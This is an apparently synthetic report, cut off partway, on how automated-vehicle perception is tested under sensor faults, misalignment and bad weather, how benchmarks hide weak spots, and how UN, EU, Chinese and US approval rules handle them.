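# Testing automated-vehicle perception under sensor failure, misalignment and adverse environments

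## How automated vehicles perceive the road, and what standard benchmarks leave out

An automated vehicle measures the road with cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar. Software then turns the measurements into a list of objects, lanes and free space, a step called perception. *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) describes how perception usually feeds planning, which chooses a path and speed, and planning feeds control, which operates the steering and brakes. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner cannot make the vehicle brake for that person.

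Developers train most perception software on recorded drives and compare it by its scores on recorded drives. Most of these drives were made in decent weather with sensors that worked properly. Road authorities have a harder problem, because the vehicles they admit will meet fog, and some will drive with a dirty lens or a lidar knocked out of line by a parking bump. Testing for this means creating such conditions deliberately, at a known severity, and recording what the vehicle does.

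### What the sensors measure and how software combines them

A camera records colour, edges and brightness in fine detail, so it is better than lidar or radar for recognising what an object is. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate that from geometry. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes, though some models measure a shift in frequency instead. It produces a three-dimensional cloud of points that is accurate to a few centimetres but sparse. Radar uses radio waves and also measures an object's speed directly through the Doppler effect, the change in frequency when a wave bounces off something moving. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) gives typical ranges of 50 to 150 m for lidar and 200 to 300 m for radar, though radar returns even fewer points and places them less precisely.

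Wavelength explains much of how these sensors behave in bad weather. Lidar uses infrared light of 850 to 1550 nanometres, which according to Paek and colleagues is too short to pass through raindrops or snowflakes. Radar waves are about 4 mm long and pass through them. But radar has other weaknesses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists ghost objects produced by signals bouncing off several surfaces, interference from other radars, and dirt on the sensor's cover that weakens the signal.

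No single sensor is enough, so most developers combine several, a practice called fusion. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, sorts fusion methods by the stage at which the data are combined. Early fusion combines raw measurements, for instance by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel. Mid-level fusion uses a separate neural network to extract features from each sensor's data, then merges the features, usually on a grid of the ground viewed from above. Late fusion detects objects separately from each sensor's data, then reconciles the detections.

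All of this depends on the software having the right position and angle for every sensor. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) gives these values for Waymo's recording vehicles as one matrix per sensor, which converts the sensor's coordinates into the vehicle's. The sensors' timing also has to match. The paper reports that camera and lidar agree to within about 7 milliseconds, in which time a car at 108 km/h travels 21 cm.

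Extra sensors do not always make a vehicle more robust. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) points out that when software couples camera and lidar tightly, bad data from one can corrupt good data from the other. A tester therefore cannot assume that a vehicle with three kinds of sensor will cope with the loss of one.

### Three kinds of adverse condition

Three kinds of problem from outside the software, here called adverse conditions, can disrupt perception. In a sensor failure, a fault or blockage causes a sensor to deliver no data, late data or wrong data, as when a passing truck throws mud over the front camera. In a sensor misalignment, the sensor works, but its true position, angle or clock differs from the values in the software, as when a garage replaces a windscreen and leaves the camera behind it half a degree off. An adverse environment is weather, light or airborne matter outside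 the vehicle that limits what its sensors can measure, such as morning fog on a motorway.

Sensor failure, misalignment and adverse environments need different tests. A sensor failure is an abrupt change of state, such as when a camera stops delivering images. The tester can choose when to trigger the fault and measure how long the system takes to respond.

A misaligned sensor gives no obvious sign of a fault. The images stay sharp and the point cloud stays dense, and the only error is in the recorded alignment, which the software assumes is correct. An error of half a degree shifts the apparent position of an object 100 m away by 87 cm, enough to place a car driving near the lane marking in the wrong lane. Testing for this requires establishing the sensor's true alignment first and then changing it by known amounts.

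Fog, rain and snow vary continuously in intensity. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes snow as a spectrum from a light dusting to a complete whiteout. Perception usually gets worse gradually as conditions become more severe, so a test result means little without a severity level, which is a defined step on the physical scale, such as fog with 50 m visibility. The tester also has to measure whether the fog in the test hall matched that level.

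These categories are harder to separate on the road. Paek and colleagues photographed their sensors after a five-minute drive in heavy snow and found the front camera lens and the lidar surface covered. A test that only adds falling snowflakes to the image would miss this blockage. Possenti and colleagues classify problems by cause, so they put mud and ice under the environment, and they have a separate category for combined faults. Treating a covered lens as a failure, whatever covered it, seems more useful for a tester who has to decide what to inject and what response to expect.

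Engineering standards also separate these problems. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, software and calibration faults under ISO 26262 and weather under ISO 21448. Many companies probably handle the two in different documents and with different teams, although a vehicle may encounter both on the same trip.

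### Who is driving, and who checks

The approval requirements for fog depend on the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light for which the manufacturer declares that it designed the system. Waymo, for example, says that it sets guidelines for when its vehicles operate according to local conditions. Even if the ODD excludes dense fog, the test programme still has to include it, because fog can form in the middle of a trip. The vehicle must then recognise that it is leaving its ODD and bring the trip to a safe end.

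The danger of a perception failure also depends on whether a human is supposed to be watching. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it and remains the driver. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while active, without human supervision. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for driver assistance, allows for the possibility that such a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions, because the driver can compensate. Only an ADS may let the driver disengage, since it must manage every situation reasonably expected within its operational design domain (ODD). A camera that fails without warning is dangerous in either case, but an ADS has no supervising driver to compensate.

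In practice, human supervision is a weaker safeguard than this division suggests. The UNECE text warns that drivers supervise less as a system gets better. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international federation of motoring clubs, raises a similar concern about drivers who mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones.

Countries differ in when they require the evidence. Under type approval, a government authority approves a vehicle type before sale, based on tests and documents. In the UNECE regulation, which sets out a typical procedure, the manufacturer applies, describes the system's design and provides a representative vehicle. The authority grants an approval number if the type meets the requirements. The European Union uses type approval for all new vehicles and belongs to a 1958 UN agreement whose members recognise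 one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) has circulated a draft regulation on ADS under the same agreement.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with the federal standards. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, does not approve vehicles, but it has tested them against those standards from time to time since 1968. A European authority can therefore ask for fog test results before the first car is sold, while NHTSA may see them only when it investigates.

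### How a standard benchmark produces a score

Developers compare perception software using standard benchmarks. Each benchmark consists of a public collection of recorded drives, in which people have drawn a box around each object, and a scoring rule. Developers train their software on one part of the recordings and run it on another, and a program compares the software's boxes with the human-drawn ones.

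Two of these collections appear throughout the research literature. nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and one lidar. Annotators labelled objects from 23 classes twice per second. The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 scenes of the same length from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, with about 12 million boxes marking objects in the lidar data alone.

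The main score, mean average precision (mAP), is based on recall and precision. Recall is the share of real objects that the software finds, and precision is the share of its reported objects that are real. The software attaches a confidence to each detection. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but tends to reduce precision, because it admits more false alarms along with more real objects. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the labelled centre, measured on the ground. Caesar and colleagues calculate average precision for ten classes of object at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, then take the mean of the forty results to get mAP.

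A detector can find a car and still get its speed badly wrong, which matters for planning. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) therefore also includes five average errors for the objects found: position in metres, size, orientation in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing.

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

The sum runs over the five errors, and an error of 1 or more adds nothing to the score. Two detectors from 2019 show how these errors affect NDS. PointPillars, which uses only lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses only camera images, had almost the same mAP, at 30.5% and 30.4%. But MonoDIS's speed estimates were off by 1.55 m/s on average, compared with 0.32 m/s for PointPillars, and it located objects less accurately. Its NDS was therefore 38.4%, compared with 45.3% for PointPillars. Scores have since risen, from 52.8%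 mAP for the best entry in the 2019 nuScenes challenge to 72.5% for Zhao and colleagues' detector, which fuses camera and lidar data and has an NDS of 74.4%.

### What the score leaves out

These numbers describe the conditions in the recordings. Caesar and colleagues count rain in 19.4% of the labelled nuScenes frames and night in 11.6%. In the Waymo Open Dataset, 102 of the 1,000 training and validation scenes are at night, and *SPG* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports dry weather in 99.40% of the frames. Paek and colleagues compared the weather in a dozen datasets and list neither fog nor snow for nuScenes or Waymo. Some of the San Francisco recordings may contain untagged mist, but without a tag it gets no separate score.

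*Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) notes that the vast majority of public driving datasets contain no foggy scenes, partly because real fog is rare. *FogDrive* (2026) reviews the separate datasets that researchers have made for bad weather. One covers about 10,000 km of driving with natural fog and snow. Others are small. A snow dataset has 7,000 frames, and a camera-only dataset has about 1,000 fog images with no measurements of the fog's density.

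Adding some fog to a benchmark would not solve the problem if the result were still a single average. Suppose that a detector has a recall of 0.98 in clear weather, 0.90 in rain and 0.40 in fog, and that these make up 90%, 9% and 1% of driving. Its average recall is

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.967

or about 0.97. The detector misses six objects out of ten in fog, and the average barely registers it. If it found nothing at all in fog, the figure would still be 0.963. The incentives are also poor. Raising recall in fog all the way to 0.98 would add less than 0.006 to the average, while one extra percentage point in clear weather would add 0.009. A developer who works to improve the average has little reason to work on fog.

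Xu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, measured one such hidden gap. They trained PointPillars on the Waymo Open Dataset and ran it on a companion set from Kirkland in which every frame is rainy. Average precision for vehicles fell from 56.5 to 34.7. The same detector scored 56.0 on dry frames from Kirkland, so the change of town did not cause the drop. In the rain, the number of missing lidar points per frame nearly doubled, and the average vehicle had 222 points on it, down from 306 in the original data. This is one lidar-only detector from 2021, and a recent system with several sensors would probably lose less. But nobody could have used the original score to predict the drop, because almost none of the frames used to compute it were wet.

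The nuScenes labels can also omit objects, because annotators marked an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. If heavy rain blocks every lidar and radar return from a cyclist, the cyclist can go unlabelled, and the benchmark does not penalise the detector for missing them. It is unclear how often this happened, but the error would inflate detection scores most in the worst conditions.

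Sensor failure and misalignment are absent almost by design, because the teams behind both datasets took care to calibrate and synchronise their sensors. This is useful for training, but a fault test needs data from sensors that have failed or are misaligned. Possenti and colleagues find that even the datasets for adverse driving concentrate on weather and have little on hardware or calibration faults. These scores also don't measure what a vehicle would have done next, such as whether it would have detected the problem and slowed down.

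A high score on a standard benchmark is good evidence that a detector finds common objects in ordinary conditions, in cities like those where the teams recorded the data. A detector that scores badly there is a poor candidate for harder conditions. But the score is much weaker evidence of which of two good detectors will perform better in bad weather. Zhao and colleagues list two detectors, CMT and DeepInteraction, whose scores differ by 0.4 points of mAP on the original nuScenes recordings. On a corruption benchmark, a copy of the data that software has altered to imitate bad weather, CMT scores 6.6 points higher than DeepInteraction in fog and 3.9 points lower in rain.

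## What certification rules require today

A benchmark score gives a road authority very little information about performance in fog or with a failed camera or misaligned lidar, so the authority depends on whatever further evidence it can legally demand. As of December 2026, the legal requirements are broad but contain few numbers. UN and EU rules require manufacturers to deal with bad weather and faults, while the United States has no federal rule specific to automated driving. None of the three specifies a fog density or rainfall rate in which an automated vehicle must perform.

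### The new UN rules

Governments negotiate vehicle rules in the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement on mutual recognition of type approvals, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include countries without type approval, such as the United States.

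No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027, and would take effect on the day of adoption. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force about a month after the June vote, which does not match the treaty notice for No. 185.

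GTR No. 26 has no effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory starts a national process to adopt some or all of the text, and a signatory that finds it cannot do so sends WP.29 a written explanation.

Both texts rest on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When presenting them in March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

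A safety case starts from the claim that the system is free of unreasonable risk in its operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer splits this into narrower, checkable claims, for example that the vehicle detects a pedestrian early enough to stop in rain up to a stated intensity. Each narrower claim needs evidence and an argument for why that evidence is enough. The evidence can come from simulation, track tests and road tests. Most disagreements will probably be over whether it is enough. Twenty successful stops in artificial rain support the claim only if the artificial rain resembles real rain and the runs included difficult cases, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing at night. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft GTR, authorities would judge whether the evidence and test environments are suitable, and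 could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

The performance clauses are general. Sidley quotes one under which the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and another that requires the system to detect and respond to whatever is relevant to its driving task. The manufacturer must describe the ODD, including its weather and lighting, but the draft has no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no technology. So a manufacturer whose ODD includes fog must argue that the vehicle is safe in fog, and the authority decides whether to ask for a test.

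The required general safety level is that of a competent and careful human driver. This standard is sensible but hard to apply in bad weather. Careful drivers slow down in fog, but people disagree about how much, and many drive too fast. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which summarises papers from the UN working groups, includes a July proposal for guidance under which the careful driver would remain a general concept and manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it. The manufacturer would then supply both the vehicle's performance and the human baseline for judging it.

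The main requirement for failures is that a system that cannot continue driving must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", roughly a safe stop. A British paper in the same collection lists faults and departures from the ODD among the reasons for doing so. In September 2026, three months after WP.29 adopted the text, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked to change the rules for features that can hand control to a person. They want the feature itself to make the stop if too little time remains for a handover, because the person might be unprepared. A camera failure at motorway speed could create this situation.

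A guidance and interpretation document will accompany both sets of rules, explaining what evidence might satisfy each requirement in normal driving, in critical situations and after failures. WP.29 could adopt it in March 2027. The document should make authorities more consistent, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the draft as adding no new obligations. An authority could therefore cite an example from it to press for a fog test, but a manufacturer could still comply by offering different evidence.

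### The EU rules for driverless vehicles

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that serve a predefined area, vehicles that run between two hubs on a predefined route, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer has to submit a description of the system, an analysis of its hazards and the results of its own tests. The national authority, or a technical service (a testing organisation that acts for it), then conducts or witnesses further tests.

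Under point 3.1.4 of Annex II, the manufacturer sets the limits of the ODD. Point 3.1.4.1 lists conditions the system must be able to recognise, including rain, snow, fog, mist, time of day and light intensity. If the manufacturer excludes fog from the ODD, a vehicle that encounters fog must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place and normally decelerating at no more than 4 m/s².

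The manufacturer sets the lowest visibility at which its vehicle may drive in fog. One company might choose 200 m and another 50 m. Both can comply, although the second vehicle has to drive in much harder conditions and the first has to recognise much thinner fog. Without a common scale, it is hard to tell from the approvals which vehicle copes better.

The regulation does fix numbers for avoiding collisions. One set applies when a slower vehicle cuts in ahead. The system must avoid a crash if the time to collision at that moment is at least

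TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β the maximum deceleration, ρ the time needed to start emergency braking (0.1 s) and τ the time for the brakes to reach full force. The first term comes from the braking distance, and the other two allow for the delay before full braking. For most vehicles β is 6 m/s² and τ is 0.3 s. A vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers cannot brake that hard without throwing them over, so for cut-ins its β is 2.4 m/s² and its τ is 0.12 s. Multiplying the time by the speed difference gives the gap at which the duty begins.

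| Speed difference | Most vehicles | Gap | Standing or unbelted passengers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 4 m | 1.32 s | 7 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13 m | 2.47 s | 27 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27 m | 3.63 s | 61 m |

These requirements apply "independently of environmental conditions", which is the closest the regulation comes to a numerical standard for bad weather. This could limit how fast a vehicle may drive in such weather. For example, a shuttle with standing passengers that closes on a slower car at 60 km/h needs to react when it is 61 m away. If fog cuts its detection range to 50 m, it can comply only by driving more slowly.

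It is unclear how far an authority could enforce this. The duty covers only road users who were visible for at least 0.72 s before cutting in. A manufacturer might argue that a car hidden in fog was not visible, and the regulation provides no way to settle the question. On snow, the clause read literally usually requires braking that is physically impossible, because braking at 6 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of about 0.6, well above what a snow-covered road usually offers. Manufacturers can depart from the listed parameters if they document their reasons and show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and in snow they would presumably have to.

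At vehicle speeds of up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h or a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the vehicle must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. These requirements do not cover rain or darkness.

### How the EU rules treat faults and weather in tests

Point 4.1 of Annex II requires the system to detect malfunctions in itself and in the vehicle. It must diagnose its own faults, assess whether it can still perform the whole driving task, and stop if it cannot. After a minor fault, it may continue if it responds safely.

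Annex III requires the authority to test how the system reacts to a fault in any individual unit by feeding in the signals that the unit would produce if it had failed internally. This is called fault injection. A camera that sends no images is an easy case, but the regulation does not specify which faults to inject, how quickly the system must notice them, or what the vehicle should be doing at the time. The model certificate refers to "single failure", so the authority does not have to disable the radar while rain is already degrading the camera.

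Sensor misalignment gets less attention. The manufacturer must report installation specifications that are critical to performance, such as tolerances on a sensor's mounting angle, and must have processes for managing wear, especially of sensors. The regulation doesn't require a test with a deliberately misaligned sensor, such as a lidar turned by half a degree. An authority could reasonably argue that misalignment is a fault, because the definition covers any abnormal condition that can cause a failure. However, the prescribed method simulates a failure inside a unit, so it doesn't reproduce misalignment, which leaves a lidar working normally internally.

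The authority must test under different environmental conditions within the ODD. For conditions it does not test, the manufacturer must convince the authority by other means that the vehicle remains under safe control. The tests must also show that perception has "adequate robustness" against bad sensor data and adverse environments. The regulation does not define "adequate", so one authority might want a pedestrian test in heavy artificial rain, while another might accept a road drive in drizzle.

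The minimum list of test scenarios is quite detailed about traffic, but none of the scenarios specifies fog, rain or glare. The part on obstacles in the lane has fourteen situations, including a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a motorcycle standing in front of a car. The lane-keeping test must last at least five minutes. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road shape and could add weather to any of them, but the regulation does not specify which combinations to pick.

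There is also an overall risk figure. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per ten million hours, as an indicative criterion for market introduction, and allows other methods. A single average can hide bad weather here just as it does in a benchmark. Suppose that fog makes up 1% of operating hours and the system causes deaths in fog at ten times the suggested rate. If its rate elsewhere is 10% below the suggestion, the total is

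0.99 × 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.991 × 10⁻⁷

and the system still meets the criterion. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, because the manufacturer must also show that the system does not increase risk in each safety-relevant scenario. That is a useful protection if fog appears in the manufacturer's list of scenarios and a weak one if the list only says "reduced visibility".

### The special rules for automated parking

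In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added EU rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. The regulation is a step toward allowing unlimited production of these cars, which the EU had previously capped at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path.

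Under point 8.1.3 of the amendment, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, based on the general requirements and scenarios. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to. The tester places that object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp.

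This makes the test precise about location but lets the manufacturer partly decide how difficult it is. A manufacturer that declares a standing adult has an easier test than one that declares a crawling toddler. The authority can refuse an unrealistic declaration or require extra conditions, such as poor lighting. However, authorities in different member states may set different criteria for the same kind of car.

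### Lane keeping, China and the United States

UN Regulation No. 157, an older text on automated lane keeping on motorways, sets a numerical requirement for perception. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users. For a system limited to 60 km/h, this distance must be at least 46 m, which the car covers in 2.8 seconds at that speed. The system must also have a strategy for conditions that shorten its detection range, such as slowing down or not activating. The regulation does not specify how much of the range must remain in fog, but an authority can compare measured performance with the declared distance. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles use the regulation's parameters for lane changes and for pedestrians on motorways.

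China has a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026 according to GlobalAutoRegs. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not need one within their ODD. If the person in a Level 3 vehicle does not respond to a takeover request, the system must be capable of changing lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes that unsafe.

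Although the rule concerns driving, it also affects perception, because a vehicle with a failed sensor still needs a reliable view to the side and rear to reach the roadside from the middle lane. A tester could therefore check whether losing one sensor also removes that view.

The Chinese standard also shows that a country that considers the UN text too general can add its own tests without waiting for other countries. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 about a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

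US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so federal safety standards have to be objective and measurable enough for a company to test whether a vehicle complies. No federal standard sets performance requirements for an automated driving system in rain, at night or with a failed sensor. NHTSA can investigate defects once vehicles are on the road, as it has done with Tesla's driver assistance after crashes in poor visibility.

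Sidley thinks that the United States will almost certainly not copy the GTR into its own regulations, but US practice could still change through guidance. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with comments due by 31 July 2027. The possible chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs include the safety case, system capabilities, methods of validation and road works. None is specifically about weather or sensor faults, although the chapter on system capabilities could cover them. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

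US law requires objective tests but has none for automated perception. Under the UN system, authorities can demand evidence before sale, though they have few objective tests to apply.

### Fixed tests or a safety case

People who prefer a safety case usually begin their argument with technology neutrality, the principle that the law should set the required result and let engineers choose the sensors. AAMVA (2026), the association of US motor vehicle administrators, supports the draft GTR's emphasis on performance requirements over prescriptive ones. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and their suppliers in the United States, also wants rules that define safety objectives and let manufacturers decide how to meet them.

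This is a strong argument against a rule that requires lidar, but a much weaker one against a rule that requires a vehicle to stop for a pedestrian in fog with 50 m visibility. The fog test will be harder for a vehicle that depends on cameras than for one with good radar, but driving in fog will be harder for it too. A numerical requirement can be neutral between technologies as long as it describes what the vehicle must achieve. The 46 m detection range for lane keeping, for example, does not prescribe a sensor.

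A better argument for safety cases is that ODDs differ so much. A shuttle on a university campus and a lorry on an alpine motorway need different evidence, and a test list that covered both would include tests irrelevant to each. Fixed tests also encourage manufacturers to tune their software to them. A system always tested with the same dummy at the same speed in the same fog may perform well only in those conditions. The EU reduces both problems by dropping scenarios outside the ODD and letting the authority vary the parameters. Manufacturers will probably still do some tuning, because they will learn what their usual authority tends to test.

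Industry complaints show the weakness of relying on goals alone. The Alliance objects that the comparison with a careful human driver has no objective baseline, and that the draft gives no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. A manufacturer could keep testing without knowing when it had done enough. The Alliance has an interest in limiting its members' costs, but authorities face the same problem. If nobody knows how much fog testing is enough, an authority can look arbitrary when it asks for more, and critics have little basis for objecting when it asks for less.

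The Alliance also argues, less convincingly, that a flat prohibition on causing collisions ignores unavoidable limits, among which it includes covered sensors. If mud hits the lens a second before a child steps out, a collision may well be unavoidable for any system. But many sensors get dirty over minutes, and a vehicle that fails to detect this and keeps driving has a fault that its designers could have addressed. Exempting covered sensors in general would remove the pressure on designers to fix it.

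The Alliance also opposes extra requirements on how companies describe the ODD. It points out that an international standard, ISO 34503, already covers this, and argues that a loosely defined ODD increases a manufacturer's own testing burden. A wide ODD does increase that burden, but a vague one can reduce it. If a company excludes "heavy rain" without giving a rate, it can test in moderate rain and, after a crash, say that the rain was heavy.

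Authorities may also be unable to judge a safety case. The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess these systems across the full range of complex situations. If the Alliance is right, they will probably struggle even more to assess a long argument about fog that rests on the manufacturer's own simulations. A physical test is narrower, but an outsider can judge the result much more easily, for example by seeing whether the vehicle hit the dummy.

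Mutual recognition makes uneven judgement among authorities more serious, because it gives a manufacturer some reason to apply to the authority that asks for least. The UN has set up a workshop on implementation, partly to keep practice uniform, and it first met on 15 October 2026. Its participants can exchange experience and recommend amendments, but the workshop cannot make an authority run a particular test, such as one in fog.

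Britain has found a more basic problem in the text of No. 185. Its paper ADS-22-19, submitted on 30 September 2026, compares the requirements in sections 6 and 7 with the assessment provisions in section 8. GlobalAutoRegs reports that some requirements have no specific assessment, some assessments have no corresponding requirement, and others do not match directly. Britain asked whether to keep, align, simplify or remove section 8, or merge it into other sections.

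Manufacturers still have to comply with a requirement despite a mismatch of this kind, but two authorities could check it in different ways, or one might not check it at all. This would matter most for conditions that are expensive to reproduce, such as snow, because an authority under time pressure has little reason to choose to test them. Removing section 8 would make the text tidier, but it would worsen the problem unless the missing instructions were added elsewhere.

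Finally, critics argue that approval on a safety case leaves some uncertainty to be resolved on public roads. This is true of any approval, including one based on tests, and the UN rules provide for it through monitoring after sale. Whether it is acceptable depends on how soon monitoring would reveal a problem. In rare weather that could take years, during which other road users would bear the risk. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day with fog for 1% of the time, would accumulate 36,500 hours in fog per year. If the system's risk in fog were a hundred times the EU's indicative figure, or one death per 100,000 hours, the fleet would on average operate for 2.7 years before its first fatal crash in fog. Near misses and emergency stops would give earlier warning, but only if the vehicle identified them as such.

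### Combining a safety case with compulsory tests

Neither approach seems good enough alone. A safety case can cover the whole ODD but is hard to compare and easy to write generously, while a short list of tests is comparable and leaves most of the ODD untouched. A hybrid would use compulsory tests as a floor and the safety case for everything above it. It could work like this:

1. The manufacturer states the limits of the ODD in measurable terms, such as visibility in metres and rain in millimetres per hour, with a maximum speed for each.
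2. The safety case covers all conditions within those limits, and what the vehicle does when it crosses them.
3. The law fixes a few severity levels and sensor faults that every authority must test. At a level inside the ODD, the vehicle has to drive safely. At a level outside it, the vehicle has to recognise the condition and stop.
4. The authority adds some combinations that the manufacturer does not know in advance, including a sensor fault during bad weather.
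5. If the vehicle fails, the manufacturer must improve the system or narrow the ODD, and explain why the safety case predicted a different result.

The EU rules already cover much of the second and fourth steps, but they have no common scale for the weather limits and no fixed severity levels for the tests.

The common scale would help the authority decide before a test which claims to doubt and which targets to use. Suppose a manufacturer declares an ODD that includes fog of 50 m visibility, and the vehicle needs half a second to detect an obstacle and begin braking at 6 m/s². It stops in about 31 m from 60 km/h, but needs about 52 m from 80 km/h. A claim to drive safely at 80 km/h in this fog therefore depends on sensors that detect obstacles farther away than a person could see them. Good radar might detect a stationary car at that distance but have more trouble with a pedestrian.

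The main objection to a hybrid is cost, since fog halls are scarce and each extra condition multiplies the number of runs. Keeping the compulsory list short would help. The levels would also be somewhat arbitrary, since nothing special happens at 50 m, but this seems acceptable because speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and still useful. A more serious risk is that manufacturers and authorities come to treat the minimum as the whole standard. The fifth step offers some protection, but only if authorities are willing to reject an argument even when the vehicle has passed every compulsory test.

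The UN could introduce such tests in the second phase of its work, though probably not soon. A new group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and must deliver draft amendments by January 2029. Its topics include the description of the ODD, the safety case and the use of leading metrics (early signs of danger such as near misses). In October the European Commission presented an outlook for the testing provisions, which includes further work on safety-case testing and generating evidence. The group's proposals must be performance-based and technology-neutral. Fixed weather levels could meet both conditions, but one determined delegation could block them because the group decides by consensus.

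The list also includes a request from Japan to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan notes that the reasons for such a model's decisions are hard to see, and that its behaviour can be hard to reproduce. These systems may strengthen the case for testing whole vehicles. The model may not produce a separate list of objects that a tester can score, so an argument based on detection rates would be difficult to check, but the tester can still put the vehicle in fog and measure whether it stops.

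Countries and the EU can act before 2029. The EU added detailed parking scenarios to its own regulation this year, and it could add scenarios for fog, rain and failed sensors in the same way.

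## Choosing which adverse conditions to test

Before the EU or any other authority can add fog, rain and failed sensors to its compulsory tests, someone has to decide how thick the fog should be, how hard it should rain and which sensor should fail. It is impractical to keep driving until such conditions occur by chance. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) cites an estimate that demonstrating the safety of an automated system with 95% confidence takes about 11 billion miles (17.7 billion km) of driving, and that similar testing is needed again after a change to the system. Even that much driving might not include a specific combination of conditions, such as a misaligned lidar on a foggy night.

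The alternative is to derive a short list of conditions from the declared operational design domain (ODD). For example, a manufacturer might want approval for a motorway system with cameras, lidar and radar to drive in moderate rain.

### Writing the ODD in numbers

Testers need a measurable definition of a condition such as "moderate rain" before they can test it. The international standard ISO 34503 provides categories for describing an ODD. Its draft, ISO's *Taxonomy for operational design domain* (2022), divides an ODD into fixed scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements such as traffic. The environmental conditions include rainfall, snowfall, wind, illumination and particulates (airborne matter such as fog or dust). The ODD's writer must give an objective measurement for every attribute.

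If a manufacturer lists only a broad attribute, the ODD includes everything under it. "Rainfall" without a limit therefore includes cloudbursts, so the manufacturer of a system that can manage only light rain (below 2.5 mm/h in the draft's example) has to declare that limit. Limits can depend on one another, as with a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain, or include a duration, such as two minutes of heavy rain. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from a University of Warwick research department for the UN guidance document, points out that a limit can also depend on the particular value of another attribute. Rain of 1 mm/h might leave the permitted speed unchanged, while 8 mm/h lowers it.

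The declaration for the motorway system might look like this:

| Attribute | Declared limit |
|---|---|
| Road | Motorway |
| Rainfall | Up to 10 mm/h |
| Top speed | 110 km/h in dry weather, 90 km/h in rain |
| Visibility | At least 200 m |
| Light | Day and night |
| Snow and ice | Excluded |

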